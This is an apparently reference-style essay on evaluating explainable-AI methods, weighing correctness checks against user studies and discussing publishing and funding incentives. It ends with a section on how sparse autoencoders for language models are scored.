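Testing the algorithm separately can also save work. The same attribution scores can appear as a bar chart, a coloured list or a written sentence. If the scores are faithful, designers can try different displays for different audiences without retesting the algorithm. A better display of wrong scores will only communicate the error more clearly. Sokol and Vogt compare this approach to software testing, in which engineers test each component before the whole program. If researchers test only the finished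 system and it fails, they may not know whether the algorithm or the display caused the failure.

A correctness check also helps researchers interpret users' complaints. If a doctor says an explanation makes no medical sense, researchers can't blame the model or the doctor until they have independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

These are good reasons to check correctness before anyone relies on an explanation, but they don't justify testing only correctness. Sokol and Vogt themselves want user studies for new types of explanation and new ways of presenting them. They would exempt a new algorithm for an established type, such as counterfactuals, because they argue that researchers have already tested that type thoroughly on people. This exemption seems to conflict with their warning that the results of user studies often don't carry over from one use to another. A type of explanation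 that helps people choose a film may not help someone who has been refused a loan.

### Correct explanations that do not help

Suppose a lender's model counts age against applicants, and a 58-year-old asks why it turned her down. A counterfactual explanation might be that it would have approved her if she were ten years younger. This could be true of the model, but it gives her nothing she can change before she applies again. The same explanation would be much more useful to a regulator looking for age discrimination.

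Computed tests can partly check for this problem too. Sokol and Vogt mention metrics for feasibility and actionability, and a developer can prevent the program from suggesting a change in age. But the developer still has to know what applicants are able to change. Earning £5,000 more a year is realistic for some applicants and impossible for others, and the developer would have to find out from them, because the lender's model doesn't contain that information.

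The foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment are a harder case. A heatmap can show that the classifier relied on an animal's ears, but not whether it was responding to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps failed when the two classes looked alike. Across their three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more similar. If they are right, more faithful heatmaps would not have helped, because even a perfect one could only show that the classifier used the ears. They also note that any model's full list of parameters is an entirely faithful explanation of it, but is far too complex for anyone to use.

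It may therefore make sense to test the usefulness of a new format first. Researchers could show people made-up explanations that are correct by design, as Baer and colleagues did, before anyone tries to build an algorithm that produces them. If people gain nothing from a perfect version, a better algorithm is unlikely to help. Such tests can be cheap when members of the public stand in for the intended users. Baer and colleagues paid their participants £600 in total, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, and tests with scarce experts would cost far more.

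### When correctness is necessary and when it is enough

An explanation has to be correct when its user, such as an auditor, needs to find out what the model did. But it may only need to be correct about what the task depends on. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map, which leaves out scale and direction but shows the stops and where to change trains. The map works well for planning a train journey but badly for deciding whether to walk between two stations. A single correctness score does not show whether an explanation's errors are in the part its user needs.

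A good correctness score is enough on its own in fewer cases. It is enough for a paper that claims only to offer a more faithful method. Otherwise, the main case is a new algorithm that produces a familiar kind of explanation more accurately, when earlier experiments have shown that this kind of explanation helps the same users with the same task. The new explanations should also be no harder to read than the old ones.

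When people only want to make better decisions, a correct explanation may be neither necessary nor enough. Kim and colleagues' document-matching aid improved people's choices without explaining the model, while Feedzai's fraud analysts did about as well with placebo lists as with real explanations. For uses like these, researchers need to test whether people make better decisions with the aid or explanation.

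## What publishing, funding and training reward

Machine-learning researchers who invent an explanation method have several reasons to test only its correctness. Computed tests finish sooner than user studies, reviewers look for new methods, and many of these researchers may never have learned to run experiments on people. These reasons are plausible, but much of the evidence for them comes from researchers' own accounts of their field. For example, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because of the cost and delay, but they call this suggestion anecdotal.

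### Tests that fit the timetable

Researchers start to depend on computed scores while they are still developing a method. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Li and colleagues (2021) recall building a network that explained an image classifier through a few high-level concepts. They often wanted to compare thousands of combinations of settings, and showing people the results each time would have been far too slow, so they devised automatic scores. Testing 1,000 combinations on 20 people each would take 20,000 participants. No change in publishing or funding would remove the need for computed scores at this stage. But a finished method has only one version to test, so researchers can't use the number of combinations as a reason not to test it on people.

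The conference timetable also favours tests that can be computed over studies with people. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its reviews to reach authors on July 22 and gave them until July 27 to reply, followed by a week of discussion. Five days is usually enough to run another faithfulness metric if a reviewer asks for one, but probably too short even to recruit radiologists if a reviewer asks whether the explanations help them. The schedule doesn't show how often reviewers make either request.

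Reviewers may still object to a computed score. One of Li and colleagues' scores measured how many parts of a bird each concept covered, on the assumption that a good concept should cover few. Reviewers criticized it more than the team's other scores, partly because they doubted that assumption.

### What reviewers and users look for

The best evidence on the values expressed in machine-learning papers comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took 100 of the most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence in the main framing sections that presented some quality of the research as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no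 need in society that the work might meet, and only 4% made a rigorous case linking the work to such a need.

Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win over reviewers, so papers reveal what authors think reviewers want. A table in which a new method gets the best deletion score offers novelty, performance and quantitative evidence. But user studies can also supply numbers and show that one method outperforms another, so valuing these qualities doesn't rule out user studies. Birhane and colleagues' sample covers machine learning in general, ends in 2019 and includes only very successful papers. It shows what those papers emphasised, but not why reviewers rejected others.

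*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) compares novelty ratings with acceptance decisions at ICLR, which asked reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate each paper's technical and empirical novelty. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed. High ratings went with acceptance and low ratings with rejection in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. When all the reviewers considered a paper low in novelty, the conference almost always rejected it.

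These data are consistent with reviewers insisting on new methods, but they don't prove that low novelty caused the rejections. Liu and Zhai conclude that reviewers' ratings of novelty are closely tied to their judgment of a paper's overall quality, so reviewers may mark a badly executed paper down on both. They also chose extreme cases, which are weak evidence about typical submissions. ICLR asked reviewers about empirical novelty separately, so a surprising experiment on an old method could in principle have scored well.

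Users of explanation methods seem to put little pressure on inventors to test them. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen the method they used in a recent project. 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research backing. An inventor who wants more users might therefore do better to spend a month on the software than on a user study. The survey is small, and its participants may not be typical.

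### A year's work, with assumed numbers

The effect of these incentives depends on how long each kind of paper takes. The figures below are assumptions, not measurements. A researcher works 48 weeks a year and needs 16 weeks to invent a method and 4 to write a paper. A computed test takes 2 weeks, a study with members of the public takes 12, and a study with professionals takes 28.

| Kind of paper | Weeks on the method | Weeks on the test | Weeks of writing | Papers per year |
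|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, computed test | 16 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| New method, study with the public | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| New method, study with professionals | 16 | 28 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Existing methods, study with the public | 0 | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Existing methods, study with professionals | 0 | 28 | 4 | 1.5 |

If reviewers accept 25% of papers that combine a new method with a computed test, the researcher publishes about 0.55 papers a year. To publish as often while testing each new method on the public, the researcher would need reviewers to accept 36% of the papers, or 55% if the tests used professionals. The acceptance rates needed are probably lower in practice, because researchers can do other work while they wait for approval or for participants.

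A user study would have to impress reviewers a great deal to raise a paper's odds of acceptance enough to justify the months of extra work, and inconsistent reviewing makes this less likely. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2025 with little change to its main contributions. When acceptance depends so much on luck, extra work on one paper improves its chances less than it should, and a second quick submission becomes more attractive.

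These incentives can work even if researchers don't think this way. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites two relevant models. In Holmström and Milgrom's economic model, rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, selection by publication spreads weaker research methods without deliberate misconduct. Something similar could happen in XAI if laboratories that skip user studies publish more and train more of the next generation. Both models are theoretical, though, and neither was built to describe XAI.

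The table also shows a limit to the argument about time. The quickest paper to produce is one that tests existing methods with members of the public, because the researcher doesn't have to invent a method. Under the table's assumptions, even if reviewers accepted only 18% of these papers, a researcher would publish as many of them as papers proposing new methods. If time were the main problem, these studies should be common, but 77% of the XAI papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method.

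### Papers without a new method

Li and colleagues blame the publishing culture. They say computer science often discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers present nothing novel. They contrast this with drug research, where, they say, a treatment may succeed in two small trials and fail in a large one, and all three results are published. But many failed drug trials have also gone unpublished. Li and colleagues have run user studies themselves, so their account deserves some weight, but it is one team's impression.

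Studies that find explanations unhelpful can still get through review at a leading conference. NeurIPS published experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues, which tested existing heatmap methods on people and found that they often did not help. But both papers also showed that popular computed scores were a poor guide to usefulness, so they offered more than a null result. And published papers don't show how many similar studies reviewers turned down, or how many researchers never began one.

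Reviewers are probably not the only obstacle. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes helping to organise a NeurIPS 2023 workshop called "XAI in action". The organisers asked for papers about practical applications and were surprised by how few they received. If hostile reviewers had been keeping a lot of applied work from being published, some of it should have been submitted there. But a workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a conference paper, so researchers with good applied work may have saved it for elsewhere. Papers about applications also don't necessarily include user studies.

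### Ethics review and training

Ethics review adds delay, but it is probably not a major cause of the imbalance, because it clearly doesn't stop researchers in a similar field from involving people. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) examined 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading data visualization conference and found that 189 (74%) involved people other than the authors. Some of these papers only collected feedback and didn't run proper experiments. Like researchers who work on AI explanations, visualization researchers build software that presents information to people, and they often work in the same universities under the same ethics rules. According to Besançon and Isenberg, visualization studies with people rarely pose more than minimal risk, and some countries give them blanket approval.

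A lack of training is a more believable obstacle. Li and colleagues asked people without expertise in molecular biology to sort images of breast cancer cells into four categories, expecting the task to be hard enough for explanations to help. But after a brief learning period, people did almost as well as the network, which left little room for explanations to improve their performance. On a harder task, telling apart five similar types of seagull, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% with explanations. A pilot study might have revealed the problem with the first task, and a researcher trained in human experiments would probably have run one.

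Other evidence suggests a lack of training too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Suh and colleagues found leading questions and missing participant numbers in published studies, mistakes that seem to point to inexperience with such experiments. But none of this measures training directly, and careless or hurried researchers could make the same mistakes despite knowing better. A stronger test would be to survey XAI researchers about their training in experimental design and see whether those with more training ran more and better studies.

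### DARPA's programme as a test of funding

If researchers avoid user studies mainly because nobody pays for them, a funder that does pay should get many more. DARPA's XAI programme gives some evidence, because it intended from the start to test whether explanations were effective. After a call for proposals in 2016, work began in May 2017, with eleven teams developing explanation methods and another studying the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the development teams were assessing whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance.

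*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective, reports that researchers in the programme ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, or more than 1,000 for each development team. It does not give the number of separate experiments. About 1,900 people took part with guidance from the researchers, in person or by video. The other 10,800 took part on their own, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small paid tasks. DARPA had wanted to help people such as intelligence analysts, but most of these participants were probably not analysts.

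This work went ahead even though each study needed ethics approval from both a local board and a Department of Defense office. The planned comparison of the teams, however, mostly did not happen. DARPA had intended each team to test its system on one of two common problems, in data analysis or in autonomous systems. It then decided it would learn more by letting teams work on a wide range of problems. That was reasonable for exploring what explanations could do, but it made the teams' results much harder to compare. The psychology team summarised existing theories and produced descriptive models, but a computational model of explanation proved too ambitious.

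The programme shows that machine-learning teams will run user studies when a funder pays for them and expects them. But DARPA also provided psychological expertise and had evaluators score the design of each study, so the effect of money alone is unclear. Gunning and colleagues found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with experts in human-computer interaction or experimental psychology. They add that researchers tend to stay within one field and often need a push to work across several. These findings support the training explanation as much as the funding one.

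There is little sign that the practice spread or lasted. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of XAI papers with user studies stayed at around 20% from 2014 to 2020, although the programme began partway through that period. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11% for 2023 and 2024, which does not suggest a later rise, though their figure comes from different conferences. But a dozen teams could have changed their habits permanently without visibly moving the average in such a large field. A proper test would count the user studies each team published before 2017, during the programme and after 2021, and compare them with those of similar teams that DARPA did not fund.

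Corporate funding may also influence how often researchers run user studies, but it is unclear whether it encourages or discourages them. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample with corporate authors or funding nearly doubled, to 79%. Companies might prefer methods they can release quickly as software. But they also have customers to test explanations on and commercial reasons to find out what works. Birhane and colleagues did not examine whether papers with corporate ties included fewer user studies.

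### A sensible division of labour?

The imbalance might also be harmless specialisation. Machine-learning researchers know how to build and check algorithms, and researchers in human-computer interaction know how to run user studies. In earlier counts cited by Besançon and Isenberg, about 90% of papers at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, included a study or evaluation. On this view, counting user studies at NeurIPS is misleading because they are done elsewhere, and pressing algorithm designers to run them would only produce more bad studies.

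XAI researchers form fairly separate communities. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes an earlier analysis of citations among 289 core papers on explainable systems and 12,412 papers that cited them. The analysis identified nine research communities, and placed researchers who explain classifiers in a different community from those who study psychological theories of explanation. The communities exchange some ideas. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) reports that computer-science papers on XAI cite psychology papers on XAI more often than the reverse. Findings about people therefore reach computer scientists, though a citation doesn't show that anyone changed a method because of it.

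The division of labour works better in drug development, where a chemist who makes a new compound doesn't have to run a clinical trial, but a company generally can't sell the drug until somebody has. XAI has no such requirement. A laboratory can publish a method and release the software, and doctors or banks can start using it before anyone has tested whether it helps them. Other researchers may test it later, but the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues reviewed suggest that most such tests are weak. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggests that users often choose methods without looking for good evidence.

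Specialisation also can't excuse researchers who claim more than they tested. Most of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claimed a practical impact but included no user study. Unless the researchers who wrote those papers could show that impact without users, they were relying on work that another field had not yet done.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a related defence, that a field may need to produce many methods before it can establish sound foundations. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI, developed this way, with working systems well ahead of the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see whether a new method improved predictions, whereas XAI has no equally clear sign of progress. This reply is strong because, without an agreed measure of success, producing more methods won't show researchers which ones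 deserve further work.

### Changing what reviewers credit

Conference norms can change. Besançon and Isenberg cite counts from IEEE Visualization, a technical conference that later became part of the one they studied. The share of its papers with human participants rose from between 10% and 30% in the earlier years to more than 50% in 2012. The counts don't show what caused the rise, or whether changing the rules at a machine-learning conference would produce a similar one.

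In 2026, NeurIPS made rule changes that directly address Li and colleagues' complaint. Its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) say that originality doesn't require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". Authors can also label a paper "Use-Inspired" if it meets a real need of people outside the conference, or "Negative Results" if its main contribution is to explain a failure.

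The NeurIPS category for negative results may not help much with null results from user studies. The result must contradict a widely held belief, and the paper must do more than report that an experiment failed by analyzing the result in greater depth. These requirements screen out trivial failures, but they also make careful replications harder to publish. The first study to find that a popular kind of explanation doesn't help doctors may be surprising enough to qualify. By the fifth study, many reviewers will expect the result, even though a hospital choosing software would want to know that all five agreed.

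Such studies fit better in the Evaluations & Datasets Track, which NeurIPS renamed and broadened in 2026. The track's call for papers lists user studies and negative results as suitable subjects, and submissions need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so they should bring similar credit. NeurIPS gives as an example *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, which reports negative results from experiments on medical AI.

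These changes remove an official reason to reject a user study of existing methods, but they don't ensure that reviewers will value one. They also don't affect a main-track author who presents a new method and claims, based on a deletion score, that it will help doctors. Under the guidelines, reviewers are already supposed to check whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer who applied this rule strictly would tell the author to test the method with doctors or drop the claim. Enforcing the rule strictly may be the most practical reform, because it would need no new track and would not require a user study for every paper.

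Rewarding papers just for including a user study would be riskier. Researchers could meet that requirement with little effort by asking three colleagues whether a heatmap looked clear, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. Pičulin and colleagues sensibly ask for higher standards in user studies and more appreciation of good ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist that includes whether researchers tested an explanation with users in its intended setting. They also want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Srinivas, who co-wrote the checklist, says that a paper need not satisfy every item and admits that the team's own papers don't always do so.

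Registered reports would deal with null results more directly. Reviewers judge a study's design before the researchers collect data, and a journal that approves the design agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewers can also catch a bad task or a missing comparison group while there is still time to fix it. But researchers must wait for a decision before starting, which would be awkward for a conference with one deadline a year. A journal that accepts submissions all year could adopt the system more easily.

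## Explanations built without a stated purpose

Besides time, money and training, an effectiveness check requires researchers to know who will use the explanation, for what task, and what would count as doing the task better. A correctness check requires none of this knowledge, because the method's own definition supplies the standard. For instance, SHAP's credits should add up to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and a computer can check the sum without knowing whether the reader is a fraud analyst or a patient.

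If a paper promises only "trust" or "transparency", nobody can test whether its method works until someone decides whose trust matters and when more of it would be good, since more trust in a wrong prediction does harm. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes how such papers usually proceed. They state that models are black boxes and that explanations are needed for trust, transparency or finding bugs. They then present some mathematics, some appealing pictures, and a benchmark of their own on which their method wins, though the losing methods may have been designed for quite different uses. Freiesleben and König consider this neglect of purpose the most important misconception in the field. They deliberately name no papers and give no count, so this is the impression of two insiders, but others share it. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek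 and Samek, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who says that anyone who looks at what was done in these papers will be "hard-pressed to tie back the method" to motivations such as trust or fairness.

### How researchers describe their goals

CSET found that papers on recommendation systems describe explainability in different ways and do not clearly separate it from interpretability. CSET sorted the descriptions into four kinds, illustrated below with made-up examples for a system that recommends films.

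| What the description relies on | Made-up example | What researchers could test |
|---|---|---|
| Other principles | "The system is explainable because it is transparent" | Nothing, until someone defines "transparent" |
| Technical implementation | "The system lists the three past ratings that most influenced each recommendation" | Correctness |
| Giving a rationale | "The system tells viewers why it chose a film" | Correctness |
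| Intended outcomes | "Viewers can tell which recommended films they would dislike" | Effectiveness |

Only the last kind gives researchers something to measure about the viewer, and even then the intended outcome may be as vague as "greater trust".

Blurring explainability and interpretability also matters because some researchers distinguish the two. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "interpretable" for models simple enough for people to follow directly, and "explainable AI" for methods applied afterwards to models that are not. A simple model is its own explanation, so faithfulness is guaranteed and only usefulness is in doubt, whereas both are in doubt for a method applied afterwards. If a paper doesn't make clear which sense it intends, readers can't tell whether its explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

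By the same team's count, only 11% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences formally defined explainability or interpretability. About 20% emphasised theory, but the team found that the theory mostly dealt with side issues. These figures are limited evidence that papers lack a purpose, because the team looked for mathematical definitions. A paper can state in plain English that its method should help radiologists catch missed tumours without giving such a definition. It can also define faithfulness precisely without mentioning a user. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom.

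*Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence. It reviews 68 papers from 2012 to 2021 that tried to make medical imaging models transparent. Only 30 specified the end users, who were always the clinicians providing care. None reported researching users' needs before building the model, although 33 had both clinicians and engineers among their authors. Only three tested the result with end users.

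Vagueness can't be the whole cause, because at least 27 of the 30 papers that named their users did not test explanations on them. Researchers who never planned to run a user study also have little reason to specify a user, so vague goals may be partly a result of the lack of testing.

### Reasons for leaving people out

Suh and colleagues recorded why papers that mentioned human evaluation or feedback had not tested their methods on people. One reason was that a method was claimed to be explainable by design. Papers also often stated or implied that their explanations were "intuitively obvious" because they were short or in ordinary language. Others proposed a framework for explaining or evaluating AI but never tried it on anyone. Suh and colleagues do not report how common each reason was, and the actual reason may sometimes have been simpler than the stated one, such as a deadline.

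Calling an explanation short or a model "explainable by design" does not show that it helps the people who use it. Anyone can check that a sentence is short, but it can still confuse a patient or leave out what a doctor needs. Similarly, a designer can guarantee that a model uses only ten rules, but not that every loan officer can apply them correctly.

Some teams built their models with help from subject experts, which makes the explanations more likely to suit such experts. Suh and colleagues still want the explanations tested, partly because an earlier study found that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped create.

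### A means to an end

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks XAI researchers have never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, she argues that anyone who proposes a new method should name a task or class of tasks that it improves. She says they should also describe how they expect people to use the explanation, in enough detail to show why performance would improve.

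Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, set out how to specify a task. Researchers list the possible actions and the facts the person doesn't know when choosing. They score each combination of action and fact, and collect cases with known answers. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores 0.5 either way, a value chosen for demonstration.

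Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this would average 0.50 by skipping every biopsy and 0.40 by ordering one for everybody, so skipping them all is better. A doctor who could tell exactly who was ill would average 0.70, so an explanation could raise the average score by at most 0.20. If only 2 of the 100 patients had the disease, a doctor who knew only that would average 0.50, and one who knew exactly who was ill would average 0.51. An experiment on that task would almost certainly find no benefit, however good the explanation was.

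Guo and colleagues suggest measuring three things in order:

1. how much an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the data, would gain from seeing each case instead of knowing only the overall rates;
2. how much of that gain the users' own decisions do not already capture;
3. how much the users improve when they get the explanation, measured in an experiment.

On real hospital records and chest X-rays, the first quantity was about 0.12, which is roughly a quarter of the score obtained without any information about individual patients. That leaves reasonable room for an explanation to help.

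Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from a typical explanation, because a program calculates the explanation from those two things and adds no information. If a real doctor benefits, it is because the explanation brought out something in the data that the doctor had missed. Guo and colleagues call this assuming irrationality, which is a little harsh, since a sensible doctor may have seen fewer X-rays than the model. Either way, the benefit depends on what a particular person would otherwise miss, and comparing an explanation with a model can't measure that.

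Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the gain available to an ideal decision-maker. Explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added little information beyond people's own judgements, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this second result before the study was run. That is plausible, but they already knew the outcome, so a prediction made in advance would be better evidence. The hotel result also needs careful interpretation. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for real ones, so much of the benefit may have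 been unrelated to the information the explanations gave about the model.

Readers of Hullman's post objected that better decisions are not the only reason to explain something. One suggested that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use an accurate system that gives no reasons. Another argued that people are owed an explanation as a matter of respect, even if it makes their decisions score worse. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the chosen score leaves out something people value, but she said that vague XAI papers are vague for other reasons. Both readers also named purposes that researchers could test. They could measure whether radiologists adopt the system, or whether rejected loan applicants feel that the lender treated them fairly.

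### Satisfied users

If users of explanation methods insisted on evidence, researchers would have to say what their methods were for. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who did not seem to insist on it. Convenience and popularity influenced the respondents' choice of method more than rigorous research did, and many did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

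The 34 respondents' goals were often as vague as the papers'. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. When asked how they had checked correctness, 15 said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Five had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Another three had not checked and were not sure whether the explanations were correct.

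Even so, 26 of the 34 (76.5%) said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, and only one said it had not helped at all. Some of the 26 may well be right, since a developer who finds a bug with an explanation can usually confirm that the bug was real. But someone who wanted to enhance trust can't check the result this way. In the document-matching experiment, most people who saw SHAP highlights called them helpful even though the highlights made them less accurate. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked their explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

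We can learn little about commercial customers from the survey, because 24 of the 34 respondents worked in universities and only six in industry. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* partly fills this gap with interviews of 14 practitioners from 11 companies. They too had differing views of explainability, and often complained about the lack of a standard approach. They frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand how models work, but typically used tailored approaches to meet other people's specific needs. Some companies may therefore think harder about users than researchers do.

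### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for papers on explainable AI. The items are a clear definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They give "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague.

Suppose a paper says, "Our method makes fraud detection transparent and helps analysts trust the model." The table applies the checklist to that claim, with made-up targets.

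| Checklist item | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Definition | For each warning sign on a payment, the panel shows how far the fraud score would fall if that sign alone were cleared up |
| Refutable claim | Analysts with the panel lose at least one percentage point less revenue than analysts with the score alone, and take no more than five extra seconds per payment |
| Faithfulness | The model scores the payment again with the sign cleared up, and the fall matches the number on the panel |
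| Application | An analyst decides which warning sign to ask the customer about before approving or rejecting the payment |
| Evaluation in context | Fraud analysts review real payments, assigned at random to the score alone, the panel, or a placebo panel |

For the made-up payment at the start of this reference, the panel would show 220 points for the address mismatch and 140 for the new device, instead of SHAP's 170 and 90. Specifying the purpose also makes correctness easier to check, because researchers can rerun the model to get the correct values, which they usually don't have.

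The new claim is riskier to make because an experiment could show that it is false. It is also narrower, since it covers one decision by one kind of analyst, while a claim about "transparency" might interest banks, hospitals and courts. Researchers who want a wide audience therefore have some reason to stay vague, even though writing the table takes very little work compared with running the study.

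Because not every research team could run that study, Moshkovitz and colleagues allow an easier substitute for the last item. Researchers could calculate a score if earlier experiments had shown that it predicts how well people do that particular task. They would treat a property such as brevity as a guess about what helps, and test it for each task. This is sensible, but few such scores exist yet, and in tests the common ones have mostly predicted people's performance poorly.

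### Research with no user in view

Scientists often study something before they know how it will be used, and requiring researchers to name a user for every explanation method could stop good exploratory work. Moshkovitz and colleagues largely accept this. They criticize methods that claim to help somebody, and exempt research that studies the insides of models mainly for scientific understanding. They also say researchers may start anywhere, for example from an interesting property, as long as they eventually connect it to a definition, a test and a use.

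Freiesleben and König are stricter. They reply that without an accepted definition of explainability, only a purpose connects these methods to the real world. In their view, a technique should probably be discarded if its inventor can't imagine it helping anyone in any setting. But they don't think every paper needs a study with people. Because the number of possible explanations is unlimited, researchers have to work out what should count as an explanation before testing which ones are good. And if the purpose is to estimate some quantity from a model, researchers can compare the speed and accuracy of different estimates without participants.

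Biecek and Samek object to user studies more directly. They say that reviewers often expect tests on a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish advanced tools meant only for AI developers. This is their experience, not a measurement, but it suggests that some reviewers favor user studies. Testing a debugging tool on the public would be pointless, but developers are users too, and Biecek and Samek say that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ for a lay person, a radiologist and a developer. Their position is therefore closer to Hullman's than it first appears, because both want a stated purpose. For a debugging tool, the natural test is whether developers find and fix more faults with it.

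The exemption for basic science is reasonable as long as researchers follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim. A scientist who claims that one part of a network detects plurals can test this by switching that part off and seeing whether the network starts to make mistakes with plurals. This claim needs only that correctness check. If the scientist also claims that the finding will help auditors catch dangerous behaviour, the exemption no longer applies, because the scientist has now named a user and a task.

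## Interpretability tools for language models

Researchers who study the insides of language models have repeated much of this history in a few years. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, examines a network's internal workings to explain and control its behaviour. For a long time they judged their best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, mainly by scores that a computer can calculate without anyone using the tool. Some now test whether such tools help an investigator do a job, and the results so far are mostly disappointing. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as an open question whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

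### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning because each helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a few active features chosen from a very large set. An SAE with 65,000 features might use 50 of them for a given word. If one feature is active mainly on text about taxes, researchers can label it "taxes" and look for it elsewhere.

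Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design. If x is the list of activations, the SAE first calculates the strength of each feature, h, and then uses h to rebuild the activations as x̂:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training finds values for W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ that make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second part is a penalty, the sum of the feature strengths weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

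Researchers usually report the reconstruction error together with the sparsity, which is the average number of active features. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measure how well it still predicts the next word. The model's loss is higher when its predictions are worse, and the score, called loss recovered, is:

(L_ablated − L_SAE) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the rebuilt activations, and L_ablated is the loss when researchers set the activations to zero. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0. The score is (12.0 − 2.5) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 95%, even though the rebuilt activations increase the model's loss by a quarter. The score is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well.

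### What a good score leaves out

These scores test correctness by measuring whether an SAE reproduces the activations using few features, as it was designed to do. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited features and uses one at a time. In theory, it could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible list of activations its own feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

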